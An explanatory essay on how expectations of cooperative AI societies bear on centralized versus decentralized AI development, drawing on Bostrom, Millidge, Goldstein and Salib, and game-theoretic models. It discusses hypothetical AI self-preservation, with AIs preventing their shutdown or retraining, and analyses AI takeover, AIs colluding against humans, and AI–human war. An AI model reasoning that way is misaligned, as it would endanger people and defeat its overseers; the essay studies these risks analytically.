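# How belief in cooperative AI societies shapes preferences for decentralized or centralized AI development

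## The two strategies and the belief that bears on them

Decentralized development lets many independent organizations build and deploy advanced AI, while centralized development confines the most advanced AI to one project, or to a few under common control. People choose between them for many reasons, including trust in governments, fear of misuse and rivalry between countries. Their choice may also depend on how they expect large numbers of AI agents to behave once those agents deal mainly with one another. AI agents are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and act with some independence.

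Some writers expect AI agents to trade, keep agreements and punish cheats, roughly as people do in liberal societies. If they are right, a world with many AI systems looks less dangerous, and one reason for concentrating development among a few developers becomes weaker. Some also conclude that if AIs would build a good society of their own, human extinction caused by AI would be terrible for the people killed but might harm the long-run future less than most people suppose. Others expect competition among AIs to gradually destroy whatever is valuable, and many of these writers favor a few tightly controlled projects.

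### Where the debate comes from

The term "singleton", which is central to the debate, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to stop.

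Bostrom saw reasons to want a singleton, because it could end arms races and change the pressures of evolution if they were leading to a terrible outcome. He also worried that a bad singleton would be hard to correct because it would have no neighbors. People can emigrate from a bad state, and its neighbors can overtake it, invade it or show it a better example. Surveillance and other security technology might even make a bad singleton permanent, an example of what later writers call lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes nearly impossible to replace. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

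One of Bostrom's arguments came from the economist Robin Hanson, whose 1998 model predicted that without a singleton, rival colonists would burn up the resources of space in a race to claim them. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a world of competing digital minds called "ems", which are software emulations of human brains. Ems can copy themselves cheaply, and they crowd the labor market until most of them earn little more than it costs to run them, though Hanson did not regard this as a catastrophe.

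The blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) uses the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice for a trap in which each competitor gives up something it values to keep pace, the others follow, and all end up worse off with no one ahead. Alexander feared that self-copying minds would take this process to its extreme, and he hoped that one superintelligence with human values would stop it. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, an early blog reply, attributes much of his pessimism to an apparent assumption that everyone is completely selfish. It argues that niceness can win if people are only 95 percent selfish.

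The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws a version of this contrast in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). He uses "AI monotheism" for futures in which one AI controls everything, and "AI polytheism" for futures in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist, either in a fairly stable balance or at least for a long time. He divides the polytheistic futures into an oligopoly of a few AIs, whose individual moves game theory might describe, and a "fully diluted" world with so many AIs that economics and evolutionary theory become the better tools. In a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge suggested that a society of AIs might reinvent something like liberalism.

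### Three things called "multipolar"

Millidge's labels describe the final distribution of power. People use the more common word "multipolar" more loosely, for the number of organizations that build advanced AI, for how widely everyone else may use it, and for the final distribution of power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay in favor of the decentralized option, treats "centralized" and "unipolar" as synonyms and applies them to both a government takeover of the AI laboratories, which concerns who builds AI, and the escape of an AI singleton, which concerns who rules. It is clearer to reserve "multipolar outcome" for a world in which many actors, human or AI, hold comparable power and none can overrule all the others.

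The slogan "democratising AI" has caused similar confusion. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found four goals behind it: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. These goals can conflict. *Structured access* (2022), a paper on giving people controlled use of an AI system without handing over the system itself, uses the example of a company that publishes its system for anyone to download. This gives the public very wide access but weakens any attempt to decide collectively how people may use the system. According to the paper, there is no simple relationship between wider availability of AI and more equal power. Restricted access could even restrain the powerful, for instance if developers refused to serve governments that wanted AI for political repression.

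Power can end up concentrated even when many developers compete. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, opens in 2027 with a four-way race. Three American companies sell rival AI products, two of them only about a month behind the leader, and a Chinese company trails by more than six months. By the end of 2028, a single AI, Consensus-1, runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces a treaty that limits everyone's AI development. Because the scenario is fiction, it can't establish how likely this outcome is, but it gives a coherent account of how a world with many developers and widely used AI could end up with a single enforcer.

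How might a race with two runners leave only one standing? The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this. The first powerful AI attacks its rival as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defense as soon as it can. Call the time needed for the attack *A*, the time needed for the defense *D*, and the second AI's lag behind the first *L*. The attack arrives before the defense is ready, and one AI is left in control, whenever

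*A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose an attack takes ten days to prepare, a defense takes six, and the defending AI starts five days after the attacker. The defense is ready on day eleven, one day too late. With a lag of three days, the defender would have survived. In one of the paper's worked examples, the chance of a lone winner is at least 92 percent for someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defenses to take days. So adding developers protects a balance of power only if they stay close behind the leader, or if attacks are slow to prepare. Millidge makes a related point in favor of balance, noting that training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, so a leader with a small head start would complete few rounds of self-improvement before its rivals caught up.

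In the simple model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs cannot avoid the fight by bargaining, which rules out the cooperation that optimists expect. Their result therefore shows what happens if the optimists are wrong about the AIs involved, but it gives no reason to think they are wrong.

Bargaining does not guarantee a multipolar outcome either. In the AI Futures Project's story, the rival AIs strike a deal and design a machine, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Bostrom similarly wrote in 2005 that a singleton could form if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or if a moral code whose followers favored one another spread until everybody found it worthwhile to join. Such a singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Most later writers use the word more narrowly, for a single actor, human or AI,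 that holds lasting power over all others. Cooperation could lead to a singleton in that sense too. Millidge raises the possibility in a talk that AIs able to merge their minds would keep joining the largest one until nothing else remained.

### Four claims inside one belief

"AIs will form a cooperative society" sounds like one prediction. People who rely on it usually need some or all of the following:

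1. AI agents would mostly trade with one another, keep agreements and punish cheating, rather than fight.
2. Their rules would be liberal, in that they would protect property, contract, peaceful disagreement and the standing of those with different aims.
3. Those rules would cover humans as well as AIs.
4. The resulting world would be valuable.

Plenty of cooperation is illiberal, such as that within a cartel or among the officers of a military junta. The gap between cooperation and liberalism could be wider among AIs than it has ever been among people. Millidge imagines AIs that read each other's internal states directly, which makes deception nearly impossible. Their society might be extremely cooperative, but it would have little use for the human values that exist to keep cheats in check, and if its members went on to merge, there would soon be no separate individuals left to disagree.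 An experiment in which AI agents keep their promises in a trading game is evidence that they cooperate in that game, but whether they would tolerate a dissenter would have to be tested separately.

A group can also apply liberal rules only to its own members. Slaveholders in the early United States honored contracts and property rights among themselves and denied both to the people they enslaved. AIs may similarly exclude humans because humans are weak. Millidge's conditions for cooperative values include roughly equal power, which lets coalitions restrain any one member. Humans may not have equal power once AIs think and communicate much faster than they do. Millidge concedes that humans could be sidelined in an AI society and proposes brain-computer interfaces as a way for them to take part.

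The AI Futures Project scenario falls between full protection and none. Three AIs negotiate instead of going to war. Two of them, which have no loyalty to humans, take three-quarters of space, and the remaining quarter goes to an AI that acts for the United States and its allies. Humanity survives, but largely because one of the cooperating AIs is on its side. Without that AI, it is hard to see why the other two would leave humans anything.

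Whether a cooperative AI society would be valuable depends partly on what AIs are like and partly on what a person cares about. A peaceful commercial society of machines that felt nothing would have cooperation and perhaps liberal rules, but on many views it would contain nothing good for anyone. A person who thinks that AIs can flourish, however, might value a world with no humans in it, so one can believe that an AI society would be valuable without believing that it would protect humans. Experiments on trading agents will not settle whether such a society would be valuable, because that requires evidence about whether AIs have experiences and an argument about ethics.

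### Two decisions, and two kinds of extinction

The belief bears on how to structure AI development and on how much money and talent to put into reducing the risk of human extinction. These two decisions depend on different parts of the belief.

Someone who favors decentralized development to keep humans safe needs the AIs' rules to cover humans. If the rules cover only AIs, cooperation among them might make matters worse, because AIs that keep agreements with one another can also join forces against people. Supporters of decentralization on these grounds also need a reason to think that many developers would produce many comparably powerful AIs, which the arithmetic of lags and attacks shows is not guaranteed.

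Belief in cooperative AI societies can reduce concern about human extinction in two ways. AI is less likely to cause extinction if these societies would protect humans, and extinction would be less bad, at least for the long-run future, if they would be valuable even without humans. The second argument is less intuitive, and it depends on distinguishing the loss of humanity from the loss of everything valuable about the future.

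Suppose an asteroid kills every human being. Unless some other species later takes our place, the Earth has no civilization from then on. Now suppose that unaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose preferences differ from those of the humans who built them, kill every human being. The victims are as dead as in the first case. But the AIs may still be there, repairing their machines, making more of themselves and spreading into space. They would be an AI civilization, a lasting society run mainly by AIs. (Such a civilization could also include surviving humans, so an AI civilization does not imply extinction.)

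Let *H* be the value of the long-run future if humanity survives and *A* its value if an AI civilization replaces humanity, and count an empty world as zero. The long-run loss is *H* from the asteroid and *H* − *A* from replacement. If the AIs feel nothing and a person cares only about felt welfare, *A* is zero and the two disasters are equally bad. If the AIs would live about as well as humans, and in similar numbers, most of the long-run loss from replacement disappears. If they would suffer on a large scale, *A* is negative and an empty world would be better.

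How much this matters depends on a person's ethics. It matters most under total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, no matter whose it is. This is because far-future minds could vastly outnumber the people alive today. For someone who cares mainly about people now living, or about humanity continuing, the survival of the AIs is little or no consolation. Even for a total utilitarian, thinking well of AI societies is no reason to worry less about asteroids, pandemics, or an AI-designed pathogen that kills everyone before machines can keep themselves running.

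## Why competing AI agents might settle on cooperation and liberal norms

Competition might lead AI agents to cooperate. In a December 2025 talk, Beren Millidge argued that competition does not always destroy values such as friendship, kindness and a sense of fairness, because the fierce competition that shaped our ancestors left humans with them. He was responding to Scott Alexander's fear that self-copying minds would sacrifice everything they value to keep pace with one another.

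### From coalitions to liberalism

Agents can come to cooperate without being kind. Suppose a hundred equally strong agents are all fighting one another, and ten of them agree to stop and act together. The ten can now defeat the others one at a time, so the other ninety have to join the group or form groups of their own.

Each member of a coalition does best by taking a share of the winnings while leaving the fighting to the rest, and if enough members do this, the coalition collapses. To last, a coalition has to catch and punish cheats. Millidge thinks several human emotions evolved for this purpose. Anger drives people to punish rule-breakers, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too strong for the group to restrain. Children are born without knowing the rules, so societies also turn the rules into ideas they can teach, such as honor, duty and the ban on stealing.

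Liberalism becomes useful when a coalition grows large enough to include people who want different things. If they can disagree about religion and still trade, they avoid fighting over it, and newcomers can join without giving up their beliefs. Millidge calls liberalism a "value snowball technology" and notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He thinks AIs might reinvent liberalism because none of this reasoning depends on human biology. This idea, that agents with different starting values would reach similar norms by interacting, is called convergence.

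The argument that competition leads to coalitions is stronger than the argument that those coalitions would be liberal. The successful liberal powers of the nineteenth century also had coal, factories and strong navies, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from their principles. Several of them denied their colonial subjects many of the rights that citizens had at home, much as American slaveholders reserved liberal rules for themselves.

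Millidge also cites plankton, which compete intensely in fairly uniform water, yet no single species has ever taken over. One reason is that when a species becomes very common, others gain by specializing against it, much as rivals band together against a leader. Plankton are good evidence that harsh competition need not leave a single winner, but much weaker evidence about whether the survivors would treat each other decently, and Millidge grants that plankton presumably have no values at all.

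### What has to be true of the agents

Millidge expects cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions. He names several, and AIs might meet some better than humans do and others worse.

The condition of roughly equal power can hold even if one AI is stronger than each of the others. Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any single rival from being more powerful than all rivals combined. If computing power alone decided fights, an AI with 30 percent of the world's supply could beat any one of seven rivals with 10 percent each, but not an alliance of all seven. With 60 percent, it could defeat even an alliance of all its rivals.

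An AI might reach that point more easily than a human ruler. Millidge argues that ancient Egypt did not conquer the world partly because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want his throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send copies of itself instead. If the copies stayed loyal, which he doesn't take for granted, one of the main limits on the growth of empires would disappear. Mergers between AIs would also leave fewer separate agents to form a coalition.

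Agents must also have something to gain from dealing with each other. Humans want many different things, so two people can usually find something to exchange. Millidge worries that an AI devoted only to making paper clips and another devoted only to making staplers would have much less to trade. But if one is better at mining and the other at generating electricity, both can still end up with more steel and power by specializing and trading. Their goals conflict only over what to make with the steel. Trade would be pointless if each AI's only aim were to thwart the other.

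Communication lets agents form coalitions and warn other members about cheats. AIs may be much better at this than people, because they might share their internal states directly instead of having to put their thoughts into words. Millidge compares this to telepathy. The same ability would help any AIs that joined forces against humans.

A less obvious condition is that agents can't calculate the consequences of every act. Most people follow a rule against stealing rather than work out whether a particular theft would go unpunished. Millidge regards this rule as a rough summary of what usually happens to thieves. An AI with enough computing power could judge each case separately instead of following the rule. It might still conclude that stealing is never worthwhile, and its society might look orderly, but it would be honest only as long as its calculations favored honesty. More computing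 power would not necessarily let AIs do this, because each would have to predict others that had also become better at calculating.

The remaining condition, memory and reputation, is the one that game theory treats most exactly.

### When keeping an agreement pays

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents have a deal and each chooses whether to keep it or cheat. The table gives one agent's payoff for each combination of choices, and the other agent faces the same table.

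| | The other keeps the deal | The other cheats |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Keep the deal** | 3 | 0 |
| **Cheat** | 5 | 1 |

If two agents meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A cheater gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose they keep meeting, with no known last round. Each follows a policy of permanent retaliation, which means keeping the deal until the other cheats and then cheating forever. Call the payoff for cheating a partner who keeps the deal *T*, the payoff when both keep it *R*, and the payoff when both cheat *P*. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. An agent who always keeps the deal gets

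*R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *w*).

An agent who cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every later round:

*T* + *wP* + *w*²*P* + … = *T* + *wP* / (1 − *w*).

Keeping the deal is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives *R* ≥ *T* − *wT* + *wP*, and rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. An agent that cheats gains an extra 2 today but loses 2 in every later round. At a weight of exactly 0.5, those later losses add up to 2, so the agent does equally well by cheating or cooperating.

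The weight *w* combines patience with the chance that there will be another round. AIs do not age, and Millidge expects them to have longer time horizons than people. But a developer may retrain or replace an AI within months. Even a perfectly patient AI would do better to cheat if the chance of another round was below one half, unless it cared about its successors and they inherited its reputation.

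Slow detection makes cooperation harder too. If the victim takes *k* rounds to notice, the cheat collects *T* each round, and the condition becomes *w*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*). In this example, a delay of three rounds raises the required weight from 0.5 to about 0.79, and a delay of ten raises it to about 0.93. AIs that could inspect each other's code might catch cheats almost immediately. They could also keep complete records, whereas people, as Millidge observes, tend to forget what someone did sixty years ago. But records are useful only if the others know whom they are dealing with, and an AI that can return under a new name or act through a new copy may be able to avoid being linked to its bad record.

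Permanent retaliation simplifies the algebra, but it lets one misunderstanding end cooperation for good. Millidge prefers forgiving tit-for-tat, in which an agent starts by cooperating, then generally copies the other agent's last move but sometimes forgives a betrayal. He calls this strategy optimal, which is too strong because no strategy is best against every opponent. For example, cheating from the start does better against an opponent who always cheats.

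Even when *w* is above the threshold, cooperation is only one possible outcome. If each agent expects the other to cheat forever, neither gains by being the only one to keep the deal. Repeated play can also support very unequal arrangements. Suppose one agent keeps every deal while the other keeps only every second one. The first averages 1.5 per round and the second 4. With a weight of 0.9 on the future, the first agent will still accept this if the alternative is mutual cheating, which gives each agent 1 per round.

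### Peace on the stronger side's terms

The bargaining model of war helps show how power affects the terms of a deal between two sides that could fight instead. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* takes this model from the political scientist James Fearon. The model treats war as a lottery in which each side has some chance of winning the whole prize. Because fighting harms both sides, there is normally some division of the prize that both prefer to war.

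Suppose the prize is worth 1, side A has a 0.95 chance of winning, and war would do 0.05 of damage to each side. A expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 from fighting, so it will accept any share of at least 0.90. B expects 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, so it will accept any share. Any division that gives A between 0.90 and 1 can therefore keep the peace, which leaves B with at most a tenth of the prize and possibly almost nothing.

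More generally, A's share must lie between its chance of winning minus its own losses from fighting and its chance of winning plus B's losses from fighting. Larger losses widen the range of peaceful deals, but the range moves with the balance of power. In this bargaining model, B keeps only what A would lose too much by taking, whereas liberal norms would protect B's property even if B was too weak to defend it. Peace therefore doesn't prove that liberal norms hold, and a long peace between AIs and humans could leave humans with very little.

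Goldstein measures the losses from war as a fraction of the prize. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the prize, each side expects 0.4 of the prize from fighting, so any division between 40–60 and 60–40 is better for both. If one side has a 0.95 chance of winning and war destroys a tenth, the weaker side expects only 0.045 from fighting, so it can refuse a smaller share than that but can't count on a larger one.

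He nevertheless thinks that war between AIs and humanity is a serious risk, because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Go back to the first example, but suppose B wrongly puts its own chance at 0.40. It now demands at least 0.35 while A demands at least 0.90, and no division can satisfy both. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect mistakes like this:

- A score on an AI test does not translate into a chance of military victory.
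- Nobody has any record of earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from.
- Some people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent at all.

Changes in power create a different problem. Suppose humans would have a 0.7 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.2 chance next year, and war again reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. Humans expect 0.65 from fighting now. If they wait, the AIs will be able to demand at least 0.75, leaving humans with 0.25 or less. Both sides would do better with a lasting deal that gave humans 0.70 than with war today, but the AIs would have reason to reopen it next year. Humans may therefore attack now, and the AIs, expecting this, may try to attack first. Some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. An AI would become weaker by accepting an off-switch and stronger by gaining the right to improve itself.

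Once a war begins, the two sides may also struggle to find limits that both would recognize and observe. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. But Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians or territory of their own, and that their data centers may stand inside human cities.

Some of these problems would be milder among AIs. Two AIs of similar design might judge each other's strength fairly accurately, and each would have data centers at risk. Rapid changes in power would remain a danger, since one AI could pull ahead with a new round of training. But on balance, Goldstein's reasons for expecting war apply more strongly between AIs and humans than between AIs, so a peaceful AI society might not be peaceful toward people.

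Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and perhaps giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests building AIs with very different designs to make it harder for them to act together against humans. Such differences would hinder the easy communication that Millidge counts on, so a policy that protected people from an alliance of AIs might also make it harder for AIs to cooperate with each other.

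Even if AIs would eventually converge on peaceful institutions, they might not do so in time. Human societies developed theirs over a very long period, and Goldstein fears that AI developers, who build new agents without much thought for history or culture, won't find a peaceful arrangement quickly enough.

### Contract and property rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a deliberate way to bring about cooperation, which is to give AIs some of the legal rights that corporations already have. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, their article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that this would make humans safer.

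The argument starts with a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". The law currently treats an AI as its owner's property. If the AI's goals differ from its owner's, the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and an AI that can plan ahead has good reason to prevent this. In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing.

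These are the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand, so attacking is again the better choice whatever the other side does. Repetition doesn't solve the problem this time, because an attack is meant to disempower the victim permanently, leaving it unable to retaliate in the next round. The threat of legal punishment doesn't deter the AI either, because it already expects to be shut down.

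Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a simple right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Suppose that under this right an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans who exploit its labor get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that total could give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since every gain for the AI is a loss for them.

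Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without courts, this deal is a small prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But if the victim of a broken contract can sue, a breach by one side leaves each with 2, and keeping the contract becomes the best choice. A treaty in which humans and AIs promised never to attack each other would not work the same way, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. So Salib and Goldstein rely on many ordinary deals, each small enough for a court to handle. At 3 per deal, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a surprise attack.

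That total gives a deal in the distant future the same weight as a deal today. Discounting future deals can make cooperation fail altogether, although Salib and Goldstein say it would, in general, simply raise the number of deals required. If each deal counts *w* times as much as the one before it, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − *w*), which reaches 5,000 only if *w* is at least 0.9994. At that value, a deal about 1,155 deals away counts half as much as a deal today. With one deal a day, that is a little over three years away, but with a thousand deals a day it is just over one day. Salib and Goldstein have billions of agreements in mind, so the condition may be easy to meet. It would be much harder to meet for an AI that traded rarely or expected its owner to retrain it soon.

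Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side has to believe the other sees it that way. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their final game is a "stag hunt", in which mutual trust and mutual attack are both stable, so if humans expect an attack, their best response is to attack.

Their payoffs make it possible to calculate how much trust is necessary. Let *V* be the total value of continued trade and *q* the chance that the other side will trade rather than attack. Trading is worth *qV* on average, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). Trading is at least as good when

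*q* ≥ 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

If future gains are not discounted, the prospect of 1,667 deals is enough to support cooperation only if each side is 99.9 percent sure the other will cooperate. The required confidence falls to 50 percent with 2,000 deals and to 10 percent with about 4,700. The first period of trade would therefore be the most dangerous, unless both sides already expected the relationship to last. A public change in the law might help by showing AIs that humans intended to trade.

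All this assumes that humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs become better at every job. For example, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers and never had enough computer chips might prefer to pay humans to maintain its servers, because any chip it used to control a repair robot couldn't be used to look for primes. But if the AI lacked energy instead, humans would be a burden, because they need energy to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that in this case the AI would do better to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

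Evidence from human conflicts gives the theory some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies linking it to conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In all these cases, though, the trading partners were human and could still hurt each other. An AI that needed nothing from people and could win a war while losing almost nothing would have no such reason to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein agree that legal rights would make no difference in that case.

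Salib and Goldstein's proposal would give AIs some liberal rights: to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them. It would not give them a right to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their affairs fully private, because each of these could upset the balance of power or hide a change in it. Their model also treats all AIs as one player, so it cannot show how AIs would behave toward one another.

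### Cooperation without affection

If humans become neither useful nor dangerous to AIs, none of these incentives protects them, and their fate depends on whether AIs care about them for their own sake. Many people like the idea of a universe in which all kinds of minds get what they want, but the fact that this ideal is generous doesn't mean AIs will share it. Competition among powerful AIs would reward them for dealing fairly with each other, but it is less clear why it would reward kindness to those without power.

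On the other hand, people do care a little about creatures that can never repay them. If AIs cared even that much, they might let humanity live, because doing so could take only a minute fraction of their resources. Nobody knows how likely AIs are to develop this slight concern, and it would be weak protection. Their other wishes might conflict with it, or they might try to help people in ways that people would hate. Human behavior is not very encouraging either. Salib and Goldstein note that factory farming is legal and common even though many animals can suffer, and that many consumers will pay only a little to prevent that suffering.

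Similarly, Millidge's cooperative AIs might not have values that humans recognize. A strategic ally may behave just like a true friend for years, then leave when the alliance no longer benefits them. Millidge partly answers this by arguing that agents with limited computing power follow general rules and may keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. But even without superhuman intelligence, people notice when a habit is no longer useful and drop it quite easily. The difference between an ally and a friend becomes critical to human safety when the balance of power changes. Someone who values friendship itself would care about the difference even if the alliance lasted forever.

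## From cooperative AI agents to decentralized development

A peaceful society of AIs could grow out of one tightly controlled project as easily as out of a hundred independent ones. The expectation that AIs will cooperate is therefore not an argument for decentralized development until someone adds further premises. A full version would be:

1. AI agents with different goals will mostly cooperate rather than fight.
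2. People will share in that cooperation instead of becoming its victims.
3. If many organizations build advanced AI, there will be many AIs that stay separate and can restrain one another.
4. This protection is worth more than the extra danger of putting powerful AI in more hands.

So governments should let many organizations build advanced AI.

Few writers accept all four premises. Some supporters of decentralized development say little about how AIs would treat one another, because they mainly fear that a small group of people will have too much power.

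### An analogy with human politics

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he says that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people. In both cases, he thinks people should avoid centralized control based on fear and seek "decentralized cooperation".

In May 2025, Sutton used this phrase for cooperation among researchers who each pursue their own goals for AI. *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that his examples of centralized control were calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power. He compared them to tariffs and limits on speech. He had applied similar thinking to AIs at a 2023 conference session, which Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?* He argued that because people with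 different goals manage to live together, AIs with their own goals might live peacefully with people, and that we might come to treat some AIs as citizens rather than tools.

Cooperation among researchers doesn't guarantee cooperation among AIs. Researchers could share all their work and still build AIs that fight, while a secretive government project might build AIs that get along well.

The analogy with human politics also leaves plenty of room for regulation. Free countries license pilots and inspect nuclear plants, and hardly anyone regards this as an attack on cooperation. Sutton would not give self-driving cars the freedom he has in mind for some other AIs. The analogy is also limited because people have fairly similar abilities and cannot quickly make many copies of themselves, as AIs might.

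At the 2023 session, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that history contains almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. But people wiped out the great auk, the passenger pigeon and many other animals, mostly without meaning to, in pursuit of meat, feathers or farmland.

Sutton's case for decentralization depends less than most on the premise that it protects people. He sees AI as the next big step in the development of the universe and has suggested that AIs may become our successors. Anyone who would welcome such successors could favor decentralized development even if it did little to keep humans in charge. A reader who mainly wants to keep people safe would need a separate reason to think decentralization helps keep humans in charge.

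### Rules instead of good values

The Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralized AI, puts more weight on rules than on the character of AIs. Its *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of the online book *Gaming the Future*, describes civilization as already a kind of superintelligence that nobody plans. Huge numbers of specialists ask one another for goods and services, and none is powerful enough to ignore the rest. The institute would extend this arrangement to AIs instead of trying to build a single AI with the right values.

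The institute's boldest claim is that people need not worry about AIs' goals as long as AIs can pursue them only through voluntary dealings. On this view, an AI that wants more resources is harmless if it has to earn them. The institute takes the US Constitution as a model. Its drafters didn't count on virtuous rulers, so they gave each official limited powers and set institutions against one another. Some secure software works similarly. seL4, the core of an operating system, lets each program use only the parts of a computer it has permission to use, so a hacker who takes over one program cannot easily reach the others.

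This argument depends on nobody being able to use force, rather than on a prediction that AIs will cooperate. To prevent the use of force, the institute proposes computer security that holds however clever the attacker is, and physical defenses whose operators watch one another. The character of the AIs would matter much less if these defenses worked, but the argument gives no reason to expect AIs to behave well if the defenses failed. The institute accepts that voluntary cooperation could collapse if one player grew almost as large as the rest of the world combined.

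Even without force, people could lose out. A person with nothing to sell can starve in a voluntary market, which is one of the fears behind the idea of gradual disempowerment. The institute also warns that AIs may be able to make binding commitments to each other that people cannot match, and so "out-cooperate" humans.

Its argument about preemptive war does not depend on whether AIs cooperate. If one country seems close to building an AI that could take over the world, its rivals, some of them nuclear-armed, have a reason to attack before it finishes. Even if such an AI is impossible, they have this reason as long as they believe it is possible. This is a strong objection to a national project that aims at dominance, but a weaker one to an international project that the rivals have joined. A decentralized race could cause the same fear whenever one developer pulled far ahead.

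Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute lists dangers on both sides in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. With many developers, more people could get help making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and there would be a constant risk of some AI trying to seize power. With a single project, ruthless people would compete to run it, one accident or theft could be catastrophic, and fewer outsiders would test its AIs for deception. Duettmann finds these risks hard to weigh against each other. She concludes only that multipolar futures deserve more attention and leaves open how likely they are.

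She also treats cooperation as something people have to build. For example, she would like personal AIs that look for trading partners, negotiate on their owners' behalf and let others inspect their code to check in advance whether they will keep a promise.

### Would markets and democracy still work?

Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) is the most detailed defense of liberal institutions in a world of AIs. They argue that market economies under democratic government are the best way to manage the far future, including the settlement of space. They ask which institutions are most likely to steer toward good futures, without trying to describe the ideal one.

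They examine the conditions under which each of three standard arguments for markets and five for democracy works. They then ask whether AI, explosive growth or space settlement would remove those conditions.

| Standard argument | What might change | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markets gather knowledge scattered among many people | AI planners could process far more data | Still holds, because people reveal much of what they know only through their choices |
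| Markets put goods to their best use | Monopolies could grow, but deals could become cheaper to make and enforce | Holds, and may become stronger |
| Markets reward innovation | New ideas could run out | Holds, though it would matter less if ideas did run out |
| Voters pool their knowledge | Individual predictions could become very accurate | Weaker |
| Elected leaders have to provide public goods | Electorates and budgets could grow | Unchanged |
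| Democracy makes the rich keep promises to the poor | Revolution could become easier or harder | Unclear |
| Elections remove bad rulers and policies | Bad rulers could live much longer | Stronger |
| Democracy helps people with different values compromise | There could be many new kinds of minds | Stronger |

None of these arguments depends on anyone being kind. For example, a dictator with $10 billion to spend who depends on 100 generals can give each of them $100 million. A president who needs 50 million votes could give each supporter only $200, so it makes more sense to spend the money on public goods that everyone can use, such as roads and scientific research. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this to change in the far future. But the incentive lasts only while the president needs the voters, and a president with an army and civil service of loyal AIs might need neither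 the voters nor the generals.

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx. Marx saw real problems in early industrial economies, including downward pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth, and expected them to lead to a crisis. Instead, wages rose far above the levels of his time, inequality fell and political power spread more widely. Goldstein and Salib credit liberal institutions, because property rights encouraged growth and democratic governments built welfare states. Nobody could have foreseen details such as ultrasound technicians replacing coal miners.

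They use the comparison to answer the worry that whoever reaches space first will own its resources forever. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners trade, inventors find substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

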